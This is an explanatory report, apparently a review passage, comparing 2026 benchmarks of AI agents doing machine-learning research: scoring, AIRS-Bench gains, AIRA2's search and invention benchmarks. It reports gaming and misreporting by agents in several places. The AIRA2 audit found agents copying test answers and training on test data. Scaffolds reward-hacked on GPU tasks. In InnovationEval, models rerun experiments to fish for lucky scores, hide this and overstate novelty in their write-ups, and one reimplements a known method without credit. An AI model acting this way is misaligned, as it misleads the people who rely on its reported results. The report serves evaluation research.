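Five of the eight benchmarks had released the detailed results needed for a comparison. Each cell gives the number of tiers among the top ten agents (the top seven for SWE-fficiency), followed by the saturation index.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass/fail | Credit up to the reference | Credit beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 (1.00) | 1 (0.93) | 3 (0.03) |
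| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 (0.63) | 2 (0.88) | 3 (0.58) |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 (0.10) | 5 (0.01) | 4 (0.02) |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 (0.10) | 3 (0.52) | 3 (0.73) |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 (0.51) | 3 (0.55) | no data |

Giving credit for performance beyond the reference clearly improved the ranking of agents on ALE-Bench and slightly improved it on AlgoTune, which asks agents to speed up numerical programs. It made the ranking worse on MLE-bench, the Kaggle benchmark, where medals still separated the leading agents well and the graded score added noise because Kaggle metrics occasionally produce extreme values. These metrics often have no natural zero, so Dong and colleagues used a linear scale with the same floor and clip. On METR's tasks, too few runs beat the reference for the extra credit to add much information.

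SWE-fficiency shows that a continuous score can also fail to separate models. Its official score averages speed-ups in a way that lets failed tasks dominate, and it put all seven models in one tier with an index of 0.95. Scoring the same runs as pass/fail split the models into four tiers.

Graded scoring also requires a task with a measurable quantity. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a quantity with a threshold, and none of the 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Dong and colleagues sampled do. Such quantities can reveal differences between models that pass/fail scores miss. When Dong and colleagues reran 13 of the Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, three of the models tied on pass/fail. All three passed a portfolio-optimisation task every time, but Claude Opus 5's median program ran 10.9 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. Machine-learning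 research tasks are well suited to graded scoring because most already produce an accuracy or an error.

### Telling a tie from a solved benchmark

Similar scores among the leading agents are therefore poor evidence that agents have caught up with people. SWE-bench Verified stopped being able to rank its best agents while each still left a fifth of the tasks unsolved. Passing the human reference is equally poor evidence that a benchmark can no longer rank the best agents, because ALE-Bench still separates them even though nearly half of all runs beat the median human. A headline score alone doesn't show whether the leading agents are tied, past the human reference, or both.

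The most useful thing a benchmark can publish is every agent's result on every task and run, with both the measured quantity and the verdict. Outsiders can then calculate tiers, as three separate groups did for SWE-bench Verified. Readers also need the human reference, the share of runs that beat it, the smallest difference the benchmark can detect, and an estimate of how often the grader is wrong in each direction. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, adds that anyone claiming that one agent is better should state in advance what difference would matter in practice. With a threshold of 2 points, he found that 39 of the 45 pairs in the SWE-bench Verified top ten were too close to call, and that none had a clear winner once he corrected for testing all 45 at once. He also shows that the choice of grader can change which agent wins. On a benchmark of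 web agents, human experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while an AI judge's put GPT-4o first.

When the leading agents are tied, the right repair depends on how many runs beat the reference. If many do, the designers should give credit for results above it. If few do, they need more tasks, more runs or a better grader. In February 2026, the leaders on AIRS-Bench were tied and few runs beat the reference. The benchmark's score already gave credit for results beyond the record, so a harder reference would have widened the measured gap between agents and people without showing which agent was best.

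## How the gap on AIRS-Bench narrowed during 2026

In February 2026, agents had beaten the human record on four of AIRS-Bench's 20 tasks, and Lupidi and colleagues called the benchmark "far from saturated". In March, a system called AIRA2 beat the record on 11 tasks, although its developers considered only six of those wins clean. By August, an agent built on a 27-billion-parameter open model averaged a normalised score of 0.729, compared with 0.402 for the best February agent on the same hardware allowance. The gap clearly shrank, but it is harder to say how much of the change reflects better agents, because budgets, pretrained models and the use of leaked answers also changed.

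### The four wins in February

The agent running gpt-oss-120b won both SICK tasks by combining models. On the classification task, it divided the training pairs into five parts and trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa five times each, leaving out a different part each time. Every pair therefore got a prediction from a model that hadn't trained on it. The agent then fitted a simple classifier to these predictions to learn how best to combine the two models, a method called stacking. On the similarity task, the agent took a weighted average of three models' scores, while the record holders had trained one RoBERTa-large with a loss function they designed for the purpose.

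The other two records were easier to beat. The Winogrande record was set in 2020 with T5-3B, a text-generating model. The agent running gpt-oss-20b beat it with an ordinary DeBERTa-v3-large, which came out a year later. The Rideshare record belonged to a general forecasting model that had never been trained on Rideshare data. The CWM agent trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads a series step by step, on that data and cut the error by 2.7%.

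Stronger language models soon made some of these wins routine. In March, Hambardzumyan and colleagues listed the best result on each task from agents with simpler scaffolds. On five tasks, at least one run in ten beat the record:

| Task | Model in the greedy scaffold | Runs that beat the record |
|---|---|---|
| SICK, relation between two sentences | o3 | 9 of 10 |
| SICK, similarity of two sentences | GPT-5 | 8 of 10 |
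| Winogrande | GPT-5 | 4 of 10 |
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | GPT-5 | 2 of 10 |
| Rideshare | gpt-oss-20b | 2 of 10 |

OpenAI had released both o3 and GPT-5 in 2025, before AIRS-Bench came out.

### AIRA2's larger search

Each AIRA2 run used eight H200 GPUs for about 72 hours, or 576 GPU-hours, 24 times the benchmark's usual budget. AIRA2 used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro as its language model.

AIRA2 keeps a pool of candidate programs and improves them by evolution, using eight workers that each have their own GPU. Each free worker gets an existing program to improve or, 15% of the time, two programs to combine. Better programs are more likely to be picked: in a pool of N programs, the chance of picking the one ranked r is proportional to (N − r + 1)^(1/T), so a lower T favours higher-ranked programs more strongly. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set T to 0.2, which makes the exponent 5. In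 a pool of ten, AIRA2 then picks the best program about 45% of the time and the second best about 27%. Workers don't wait for each other to finish, and each can run trial code and fix errors before submitting its program.

AIRA2 also grades every program in a separate container, using labels the agent can't see. The agent trains on 80% of the labelled data, a hidden 10% guides the search, and another hidden 10% decides which program to submit. Earlier agents scored their own programs, so a bug in the scoring code could ruin the whole search. In one Kaggle contest, an agent's code compared text labels with numbers and reported an error of zero for any prediction. No later program could beat that score, so a search that relied on it would keep the faulty program as its best.

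Hambardzumyan and colleagues made three or four runs per task on AIRS-Bench. On 11 tasks, at least one run beat the record. Overall, 36 of the 75 runs (48%) beat the record, compared with 1.6% of results in February.

### What the audit removed

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then read through the agents' code by hand and found problems with the wins on five tasks.

| Concern, from most to least serious | Task |
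|---|---|
| Copying the test answers from a public source | FinQA, questions about financial reports |
| Training on the test data | WSC, what a pronoun refers to |
| Using a pretrained model that had probably seen the test problems | APPS, programming problems |
| Using a pretrained model already trained for nearly the same job | both SICK tasks |

Hidden grading didn't prevent any of this cheating, which nobody had told the agents to do. It stops an agent from inflating the score that guides its search, but the test answers were public and the agents could download data and models.

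The six clean wins were these:

| Task | Improvement on the human record | Runs that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules, spatial extent of the electrons | 29% | 4 of 4 |
| Molecules, free energy | 26% | 4 of 4 |
| Molecules, internal energy | 22% | 3 of 4 |
| Rideshare | 10% | 1 of 3 |
| Molecules, heat capacity | 8% | 4 of 4 |
| Winogrande | 6% | 4 of 4 |

The evidence is narrower than the count of six tasks suggests. All four molecular tasks use the same dataset, QM9, and AIRA2 won them in similar ways. It trained several published neural-network designs from scratch and combined them, often starting from a simple physical formula. An agent that does well on one of these tasks will probably do well on the others. The Rideshare win depends on one good run, and the average of the other two runs was slightly worse than the record.

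Before the audit, AIRA2's 11 wins in 20 head-to-head comparisons put it about 35 Elo points ahead of the human record. Counting only the six clean wins puts it about 147 points behind. The clean wins account for 20 of 75 runs (27%).

Counting every doubtful win as a loss is harsh, though, because an agent that cheated on a task might have won it honestly. Leaving out the five doubtful tasks gives six wins in 15. Counting the two SICK wins but keeping the other three as losses gives eight in 20. Both results are about 70 points behind.

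There is a good case for restoring the SICK wins. The agent chose models that other people had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, which is almost exactly the SICK classification task. This gave the agent an advantage, but the benchmark allowed it, since the 193 pretrained models that Lupidi and colleagues stored for their agents include several trained to judge implication and some trained on SQuAD. The February classification win also shows that an agent can beat the record with general-purpose models.

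The distinction between clean and doubtful wins is unclear elsewhere too. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that every win on a language or coding task raised at least one concern, yet they count the win on Winogrande, a language task, as clean, where the agent also started from a pretrained model.

AIRA2 has no overall normalised score because perfect results on WSC and FinQA would make it infinite. The other 18 tasks average 0.94, and the 15 without a doubtful win average 0.88. Several of AIRA2's losses were narrow. Its best run on SVAMP, the school-level maths task, was about two questions out of 300 short of the record, though it used a maths model whose training data probably overlapped with the test. The largest shortfalls were in forecasting web traffic and solar power, finding code that matches a description, and answering questions about film plots. Its lowest error on ZINC, the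 fifth molecular task, was a third larger than the record.

### How much of the gap was budget and search

Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed AIRA2's parts one at a time and measured the average percentile rank. They ran these tests on MLE-bench-30, a subset of 30 Kaggle contests from MLE-bench, rather than on AIRS-Bench. Most of the figures have a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
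|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Full system, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four GPUs instead of eight | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Workers that can't test and fix their code | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| No evolution, each attempt starts from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Agents grade their own experiments | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

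(All but the first row use Gemini 3.0 Pro.)

Hidden grading made the largest difference, 20 points by the end. Without it, the agent made no progress between 24 and 72 hours. Researchers had blamed earlier stalls like this on overfitting, in which a long search finds programs that score well on the validation data but do worse on new data. AIRA2's results suggest that faulty and inconsistent scoring was the cause instead. With fixed hidden labels, test scores kept rising even when the system chose its final program using the same data that had guided the search.

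Extra GPUs helped only in combination with evolution. Eight GPUs working on unrelated attempts ended at 65.2, about the same as one GPU with evolution. Going from four GPUs to eight made no clear difference.

Switching to the newer language model, with no other change, added about 10 points at 24 hours. For comparison, going from one GPU for one day to eight GPUs for three days added 19 points and used 24 times the compute.

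Much of AIRA2's lead over other systems also comes from its larger compute budget. At 24 hours it was 8.8 points ahead of the next best system, CobraAgent, which scored 72.7 on a single GPU, but AIRA2 had used eight times as many GPU-hours. AIRA2 scored 71.7 after three hours, when it had used as many GPU-hours as CobraAgent used in 24 hours. At 24 hours, CobraAgent had also won medals in more of its runs (78.9% against 72.2%), though far fewer of them were gold (16.7% against 41.1%).

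The gains from compute were regular enough to fit a formula. For N GPUs running for t hours with Gemini 3.0 Pro, the predicted percentile is

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), with g = 0.973 × log10(2.631t + 1) × log10(4.854N + 1).

The formula predicts a score of 57.4 for one GPU running for 24 hours, and the actual score was 56.8. For eight GPUs running for 72 hours, it predicts 78.0, and the actual score was 76.0. The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of GPU-hours between the number of GPUs and the running time. For C GPU-hours, the best number of GPUs is about 0.74 × √C, which means four GPUs for six hours if C is 24, or 18 GPUs for 32 hours if C is 576. To test the formula on another model, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept the constant 4.854, refitted the other two constants using Gemini 3.1 runs on one and two GPUs, and predicted the eight-GPU results to within about 3.6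 points.

Returns diminish quickly. By this formula, reaching a percentile of 90 with Gemini 3.0 would take about 95,000 GPU-hours, over 160 times as many as a full AIRA2 run. This is only a rough estimate because it extrapolates far beyond the data.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues' results on individual contests suggest that more compute would not close the whole gap. Their formula approaches 100 as compute grows because they chose a form that does so. With Gemini 3.1, five of the 30 contests account for about three-quarters of the distance between AIRA2's final average and a perfect 100. On those five, the average percentile rose only from 22.7 after three hours to 24.4 after 72. Percentiles on most of the other contests were close to 100 by then. More compute helped greatly on some problems, such as reading chemical structures from images, and hardly at all on others, such as detecting toxic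 comments.

### Choosing which experiments to run

In August, Foster and colleagues went back to one H200 for 24 hours and ten runs per task. Their agent combined the greedy scaffold with AIRA2's hidden grading and an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and averaged 0.684.

Foster and colleagues then tried to use the 24 hours better. A language model can write a new program in minutes, but running it may take hours, so at each step their agent writes 15 candidate programs instead of one. A selector, which they call a research preference model, compares the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. The selector is the same Qwen model, with no extra training, prompted to choose the more promising candidate given the programs the agent has already run and their scores.

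A second version of the selector first tests the candidates in small experiments, with less data or shorter training. It has about five minutes for this, but its prompt gives the limit as 45 because it otherwise tended to stop early. In tests on pairs of programs from 40 unreleased tasks, GPT-5 picked the better program 64.7% of the time by reading alone, 78.5% with five minutes of experiments, and 84.0% with four hours.

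Selecting by reading alone raised the AIRS-Bench average to 0.711, and selecting with small experiments raised it to 0.729. Both versions reached the original agent's final score after about 15 hours. The improvement is real but small. A randomly chosen run with either selector beat a randomly chosen run without one about 59% of the time, and the 95% confidence intervals only just exclude 50%.

To measure how much a better selector could raise the score, Foster and colleagues also ran all 15 candidates at every step and kept the one with the best result. They counted only the winner's running time towards the 24 hours, so no real agent could do this on the same budget. Choosing the candidate with the best score on the hidden validation data gave an average of 0.748, and choosing by test score gave 0.759.

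| Selection among 15 candidates | Average normalised score | Remaining gap to the human record |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.684 | 0.316 |
| By reading | 0.711 | 0.289 |
| With small experiments | 0.729 | 0.271 |
| Best validation score | 0.748 | 0.252 |
| Best test score | 0.759 | 0.241 |

The selector with small experiments achieves about 70% of the gain available from the best validation score. Even picking by test score would close only about a quarter of the original agent's gap to the record. The rest has to come from other changes, such as better candidates, more time or a different way of searching.

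The two limits therefore measure only how well this agent would do if it always picked the best of the 15 programs that Qwen3.6-27B writes. A stronger model would write better programs, which would raise the limits. The limits also don't cover the choice of which earlier program to build on.

They aren't strict limits on selection either, because the program with the best score now may not lead to the best program later. In one of AIRA2's Kaggle runs, on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms, the agent added a second prediction target and its score fell. Training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed, so the agent trained a larger model for longer and won a bronze medal. Later changes raised the result to gold. A selector that always picks the program with the best immediate score could easily discard a step like adding the second target.

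### Comparing the three results

| | February | March | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | greedy scaffold, gpt-oss-120b | AIRA2, Gemini 3.0 Pro | greedy scaffold with selector, Qwen3.6-27B |
| GPU-hours per run | 24 | about 576 | 24 |
| Runs per task | at least 10 | 3 or 4 | 10 |
| Average normalised score | 0.402 | 0.94 on 18 tasks | 0.729 |
| Check on the wins | authors examined the four winning solutions | manual audit of all solutions | none reported |

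The February and August results are the fairest to compare because the hardware, nominal time limit and basic scaffold were the same. The gap to the record fell by almost half, from 0.598 to 0.316, before Foster and colleagues added a selector. The newer language model probably explains much of the drop, but hidden grading was also new in August. Hidden grading added 15 points at 24 hours on MLE-bench-30, but nobody has measured its separate effect on AIRS-Bench.

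Part of the rise could also come from a change in the scale, if a worse run since February moved the zero point. Recalculating the February scores with the August zero points would show whether this happened.

AIRA2's rank depends on which tasks count as zero. If WSC and FinQA do, its average over all 20 tasks is 0.84, well above the August agent and above both of Foster and colleagues' limits. If all five doubtful tasks do, the average is 0.66, below even the agent without a selector. Comparing this lower figure with the August agent's score is unfair to AIRA2, because the August agent had no comparable audit.

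An audit could well have changed the August results. Foster and colleagues report two new best scores, 94.1% on Winogrande and 95.7% on SVAMP. The SVAMP score beats the human record by about four questions in 300, which could be due to chance. Both agents used general-purpose Qwen2.5 models from 2024. Hambardzumyan and colleagues had flagged the use of a maths model from the same family on SVAMP because it had probably been trained on similar problems. The general-purpose models may have been too. They are also much newer than the models stored locally for the February agents, so much of the progress on SVAMP may come from agents downloading a better model.

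AIRA2's wins look more impressive given how few runs it had. In February, the 14 agents together had at least 140 runs at every task. AIRA2 had three or four per task and still won six tasks cleanly, though each of its runs was a much larger search.

There seem to be no published AIRS-Bench scores for the strongest models of late 2026. The best results so far come from Gemini 3.0 Pro, which was already one version behind when Hambardzumyan and colleagues published, and from an open model small enough to run on a single GPU. Current frontier models would probably score higher with the same scaffolds and budgets, so the remaining gap is likely smaller than 0.271, unless an audit removes some of the August gains.

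## Improving a given score and inventing a new method

Agents' wins on AIRS-Bench came mainly from applying known techniques well. Other benchmarks require a new method, and in 2026 agents usually trailed people by more on those than on tasks that only required raising a score. But the two kinds of benchmark also differ in their budgets, starting points and human references, so the difficulty of invention may not fully explain the larger gap.

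### Raising a score

PostTrainBench tests post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a useful one. The agent gets a target test and ten hours on one H100, and has to build the whole training process itself, including choosing the data and methods. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that agents can do this work, "but not as well as humans". The human reference is an instruction-tuned model, which its developer has already trained to follow requests. This standard is demanding because developers can spend far more than ten GPU-hours on post-training.

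The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. One version focuses on the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the model's weights, and counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs in which 18 language models worked on this version without human help. Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. The published percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a record of about 2,600, so Fable 5 needed about 5% more steps than the record.

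| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap closed | Share closed after 24 hours | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 41% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 36% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 16% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 19% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

(The 24-hour shares are calculated from the published step counts.)

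Fable 5 made about half of its total progress on the first day and needed another week for the rest. GPT-5.5 scored low partly because its run was short, although it was already well behind Fable 5 after 24 hours. These are each model's best results from an average of about eight runs per model, so a typical run would have closed less of the gap.

The human record in a contest like this can change suddenly. In the version scored on time, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds in October by giving the model hints looked up from n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive words or word pieces (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026). He lists 29 earlier improvements that together brought the record from 214.2 to 132.2 seconds, the largest of which saved 7.6%.

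Suppose an agent had started at 214.2 seconds and reached 45. Before Brunborg's record, it would have closed 97% of the gap on a linear scale and 93% on a log scale. The record would have lowered those figures to 82% and 45%. Fable 5's score comes from the other version of the contest, so the record doesn't affect it, but a similar idea for optimizers would.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest set of results, from running seven models three times each on 36 tasks. In each task, the model gets working but deliberately inefficient code and has between two and 12 hours to improve it. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how the result compares with the starting code and an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an average of 0.739. The expert's solution can't score above 1, so Opus 4.7 trails it by at most 0.261 on average.

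Taking each model's best of three runs raises Opus 4.7's score only to 0.790, but it helps the weaker models much more. The gap between the strongest and weakest models shrinks from 0.237 on average scores to 0.122 on best scores. Much of the difference between the models therefore comes from how consistently they do well.

Only seven of the 36 tasks involve developing machine-learning models. Fifteen are about making computer systems faster, ten are puzzles and four involve programming GPUs directly. Every model scored high on the puzzles, and scores on the GPU tasks were low, so the average is a poor measure of machine-learning research in particular. On the model-development tasks, agents nearly always produced code that ran, scoring 0.985 out of 1 for execution. They scored lower, at 0.743, on what Li and colleagues call feedback control, which is keeping gains and recovering from changes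 that lowered the score.

Li and colleagues also had language models judge whether each model's best solution to each task contained new ideas. Only three of the 252 solutions qualified as novel. The others mostly adapted or combined established techniques, which was enough to get high scores.

Agents have passed a human reference at improving a research agent's scaffold. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a system called AIDE² for eight days. It proposed 99 rewrites of a simple scaffold and kept seven. The scaffold's average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a scaffold that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' scaffold on four benchmarks that were not used to select the rewrites.

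This result depended on careful grading. Like AIRA2, AIDE² made its selections using hidden data. On a separate set of GPU-programming tasks, the original scaffold reward-hacked 55% of the time, meaning it raised the visible score without a real improvement. The rate fell to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the engineers' version. All three rates are high enough that a person would still need to check the agents' work.

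### Matching a paper the agent hasn't seen

InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, tests whether an agent can make a discovery comparable to one in a recent paper. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe its first results, which are based on a paper about Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline, but they didn't have to rediscover SDPO. Their score was the share of SDPO's improvement that they achieved.

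Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, over five times the budget of one AIRA2 run on AIRS-Bench. Neither model had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper in training. Each had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the share fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods the model had access to.

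Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

The write-ups also exaggerated the novelty of the work. Both models described at length mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods they had drawn on. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, anyone who took the write-ups at face value would have concluded that both agents had found an improvement, and would have underestimated the gap between agents and human experts.

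Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. Its output didn't acknowledge this, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several experiments went badly. Epoch AI then gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts scored as well as the original SDPO.

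These extra tests change what the 15% means. An agent that falls short even when given the paper already has the idea, so part of its gap must come from carrying out the research. Li and colleagues found that agents reliably produce code that runs, but carrying out research also requires recognising whether a failed experiment reflects a bad idea, a bug or a poor choice of settings. Fable 5.1 apparently misjudged this, since it abandoned a method that is known to work.

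### Other tests of invention

InnovationEval examined one problem in depth, while *MLS-Bench* covers 140 tasks and is designed to reward only new methods. Each task concerns one component of a machine-learning system, such as an optimizer or a loss function, and the agent can edit only the code for that component. Shared settings such as batch size and training length stay fixed or within set limits. When the agent can edit the model itself, the benchmark rejects models with too many parameters, because a larger model can score better without a new idea. The agent also sees the complete code of at least three strong human methods, so copying the best one gives no improvement over the reference.

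Limits this tight could make a good new method impossible to write. To guard against this, the designers reimplemented every human method within the same limits and required it to reproduce its published performance. This shows that known methods fit within the limits, though a very different approach might not.

On each metric, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. Every task has at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. The task score is the geometric mean across them, so a method that fails in one setting can't make up for it in the others. *MLS-Bench* reports that frontier agents are "far from reliably matching" the human methods and are noticeably better at tuning than at inventing. Experts who reviewed the agents' submissions found that new mechanisms were rare and often poorly justified.

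The reference of 0.5 is probably harder to reach than it looks, because the best human method can differ from one setting to the next. Suppose one published method is the best in two settings, scoring 0.5 in each, and scores 0.2 in the third. Its task score is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.37. If no other human method has a higher task score, an agent that scores 0.40 has beaten every human method but still appears 0.10 short of the human level.

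In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at both how well agents' methods perform and how much they differ from human ones. They tested six agents on six tasks, with and without a prepared set of human papers and code, for a total of 72 configurations. Each configuration had 24 hours on one V100 GPU and could submit up to ten solutions. Ten of the 72 matched or beat the human record, on three of the six tasks.

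| Task | Human record | Best agent result | Configurations that reached the record, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, classifying emotions (higher is better) | 0.552 | 0.564 | 8 |
| CUB-200, identifying birds (higher is better) | 0.931 | 0.936 | 1 |
| Weather forecasting (lower is better) | 0.217 | 0.207 | 1 |
| ogbn-arxiv, classifying papers (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.771 | 0 |
| ogbl-ppa, predicting links in a network (higher is better) | 0.766 | 0.649 | 0 |
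| ETTh1, time-series forecasting (lower is better) | 0.375 | 0.505 | 0 |

The wins are narrow. The eight on GoEmotions beat the record by 0.003 to 0.012, and each is the best of up to ten submissions, so some may be due to luck. GoEmotions also has the fewest published methods in the collection, 24 compared with 81 for ogbn-arxiv, which suggests that its record is less contested. That can't fully explain the wins, though, because ogbl-ppa has only 27 published methods and no agent came close to its record.

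The agents had five wins with prepared references and five without. On ogbn-arxiv, the references helped five of the six agents, but not enough to reach the record. The agents had internet access in both conditions and could have looked up papers themselves, although Yang and colleagues found that they made limited use of outside knowledge.

To compare the methods themselves, Yang and colleagues broke 327 human entries into modules and listed the choices people had made for each one. They defined the distance between two methods as the number of modules on which the choices differ. If an agent used the same pretrained network and loss function as a published method but averaged several models' predictions at the end, the distance would be 1. By this measure, nearly half of the agents' methods exactly matched a human method, and over 70% differed from the nearest human method in at most one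 module.

The paper's headline figure, that 96.8% of the agents' methods fall within the space of human designs, is weaker evidence. If an agent made a new choice that fitted into an existing module, the researchers added that choice to the space, so a new loss function could count as within the human space. The human methods all fell inside the space because it was built from them. A fairer comparison would build the space from papers published before a certain date and count how many later human papers fell outside it.

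FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released on November 19, 2026, gives agents no score to improve. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, agents get an open research problem, access to H100s and 12 hours. They must devise their own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them, and a hidden evaluation grades the final model or method. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best average, 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the five models reached the benchmark's "high-performance level" on any of the 25 challenges. That level is a target rather than a measured human result, so it doesn't show how far the models are behind people.

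### The measured gaps

| Benchmark | Date | Human reference | Best agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Raising a score* | | | | |
| PostTrainBench | 2026 | instruction-tuned models | below the reference | agents do the work less well than people |
| NanoGPT optimizer speedrun | 2026 | record of about 2,600 steps | Fable 5, 2,726 steps | 18% of the distance from the start |
| 36 tasks in Li and colleagues | August 2026 | expert solution | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.739 | at most 0.26 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
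| *Inventing a method* | | | | |
| InnovationEval | October 2026 | SDPO's gain over the baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol, 15% (generously 35%) | 85% (generously 65%) |
| *MLS-Bench* | 2026 | best human method on each metric, 0.5 | no agent reliably reaches the reference | large, especially for new methods |
| Six tasks in Yang and colleagues | 2026 | best published result | record reached in 10 of 72 configurations | from a small lead to 35% more error |
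| FrontierML | November 2026 | none (a target set by the designers) | Claude Fable 5.2, 0.523 | target missed on all 25 challenges |

Most pairs of benchmarks can't be meaningfully compared directly, because their gaps between AI agents and human experts are in different units. It is therefore unclear whether the gap is smaller, as it first appears, when the agent only has to raise a given score rather than invent a new method.

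The speedrun and InnovationEval are the best two benchmarks to compare, because both measure how much of the gap between a starting point and a human result the agent closed, and both have results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap on the speedrun and none of it on InnovationEval, which fits the pattern of agents doing better at improving a given score than at inventing a new method. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36% on the speedrun and between 15% and 35% on InnovationEval, so at the top of that range it did about equally well on both.

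*MLS-Bench* provides clearer support, because the same agents were better at tuning than at inventing methods under the same rules. But gaps also vary widely among tasks of the same kind. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 on Li and colleagues' tasks but closed only 8% of the gap on the speedrun, although both involved improving a given score.

### Why the gaps differ

The age of the models explains some of the variation. The full MLS-Bench evaluation used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were well behind the best by late 2026. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to speed up a training script with the help of either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

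Newer models may also be better at finding new ideas. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule, which every run cut from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable improved on a more advanced starting solution, which neither older model could do.

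Still, model age can't explain the whole pattern. Fable 5 was the best model on the speedrun but failed on InnovationEval, and FrontierML tested some of the strongest models available in November. Repeating InnovationEval fairly with newer models is also hard. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general capability index in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had already been exposed to the SDPO paper. Epoch AI would need a more recent paper for each new generation of models, and the papers might not be equally difficult to match.

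Limits imposed on agents are another possible cause. MLS-Bench restricts the code that agents can edit and the number of tests they can run, and Yang and colleagues allowed only ten submissions. The speedrun results show how much a longer run can help. Time can also change which model is ahead. Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam* reports that Astra led on one benchmark until Fable overtook it near the end. A benchmark with a short time limit may therefore measure how quickly agents make progress more than how far they can get.

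InnovationEval is strong evidence that a shortage of compute is not the main cause, since its budget of 3,000 GPU-hours is large for a benchmark of this kind. The whole of MLS-Bench needs about 705 H100-hours, or roughly five per task. *MLS-Bench* also tested extra search, compute and context, and found that none was enough on its own to remove the difficulty.

The comparison between improving a score and inventing a method rests on one task of each kind, the NanoGPT speedrun and the SDPO paper in InnovationEval. An agent that could match half of all papers like SDPO would fail on a randomly chosen one half the time. Ruling out that success rate with 95% confidence would take five failures in a row on randomly chosen papers. Testing two models on InnovationEval doesn't help much, because both worked on the same paper, which may be unusually hard to match.

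The gaps on the invention benchmarks are probably inflated because their references are harder to match. Researchers rarely publish the many ideas that don't work, so published methods are selected successes, and a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fail to match SDPO. Yang and colleagues used the best published entry for each task as the reference, from an average of about 55. The expert solutions in Li and colleagues' tasks faced much less competition.

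Starting points seem to matter even more. Suppose a simple program scores 40 on some test, the best combination of known techniques scores 70, and a new method scores 75. An agent that uses only the best known techniques will reach 70. If it starts from the simple program, it closes 30 of the 35 points between that program and the new method, or 86% of the gap. If the benchmark starts it at 70, it closes none of the gap, even though its final score is the same.

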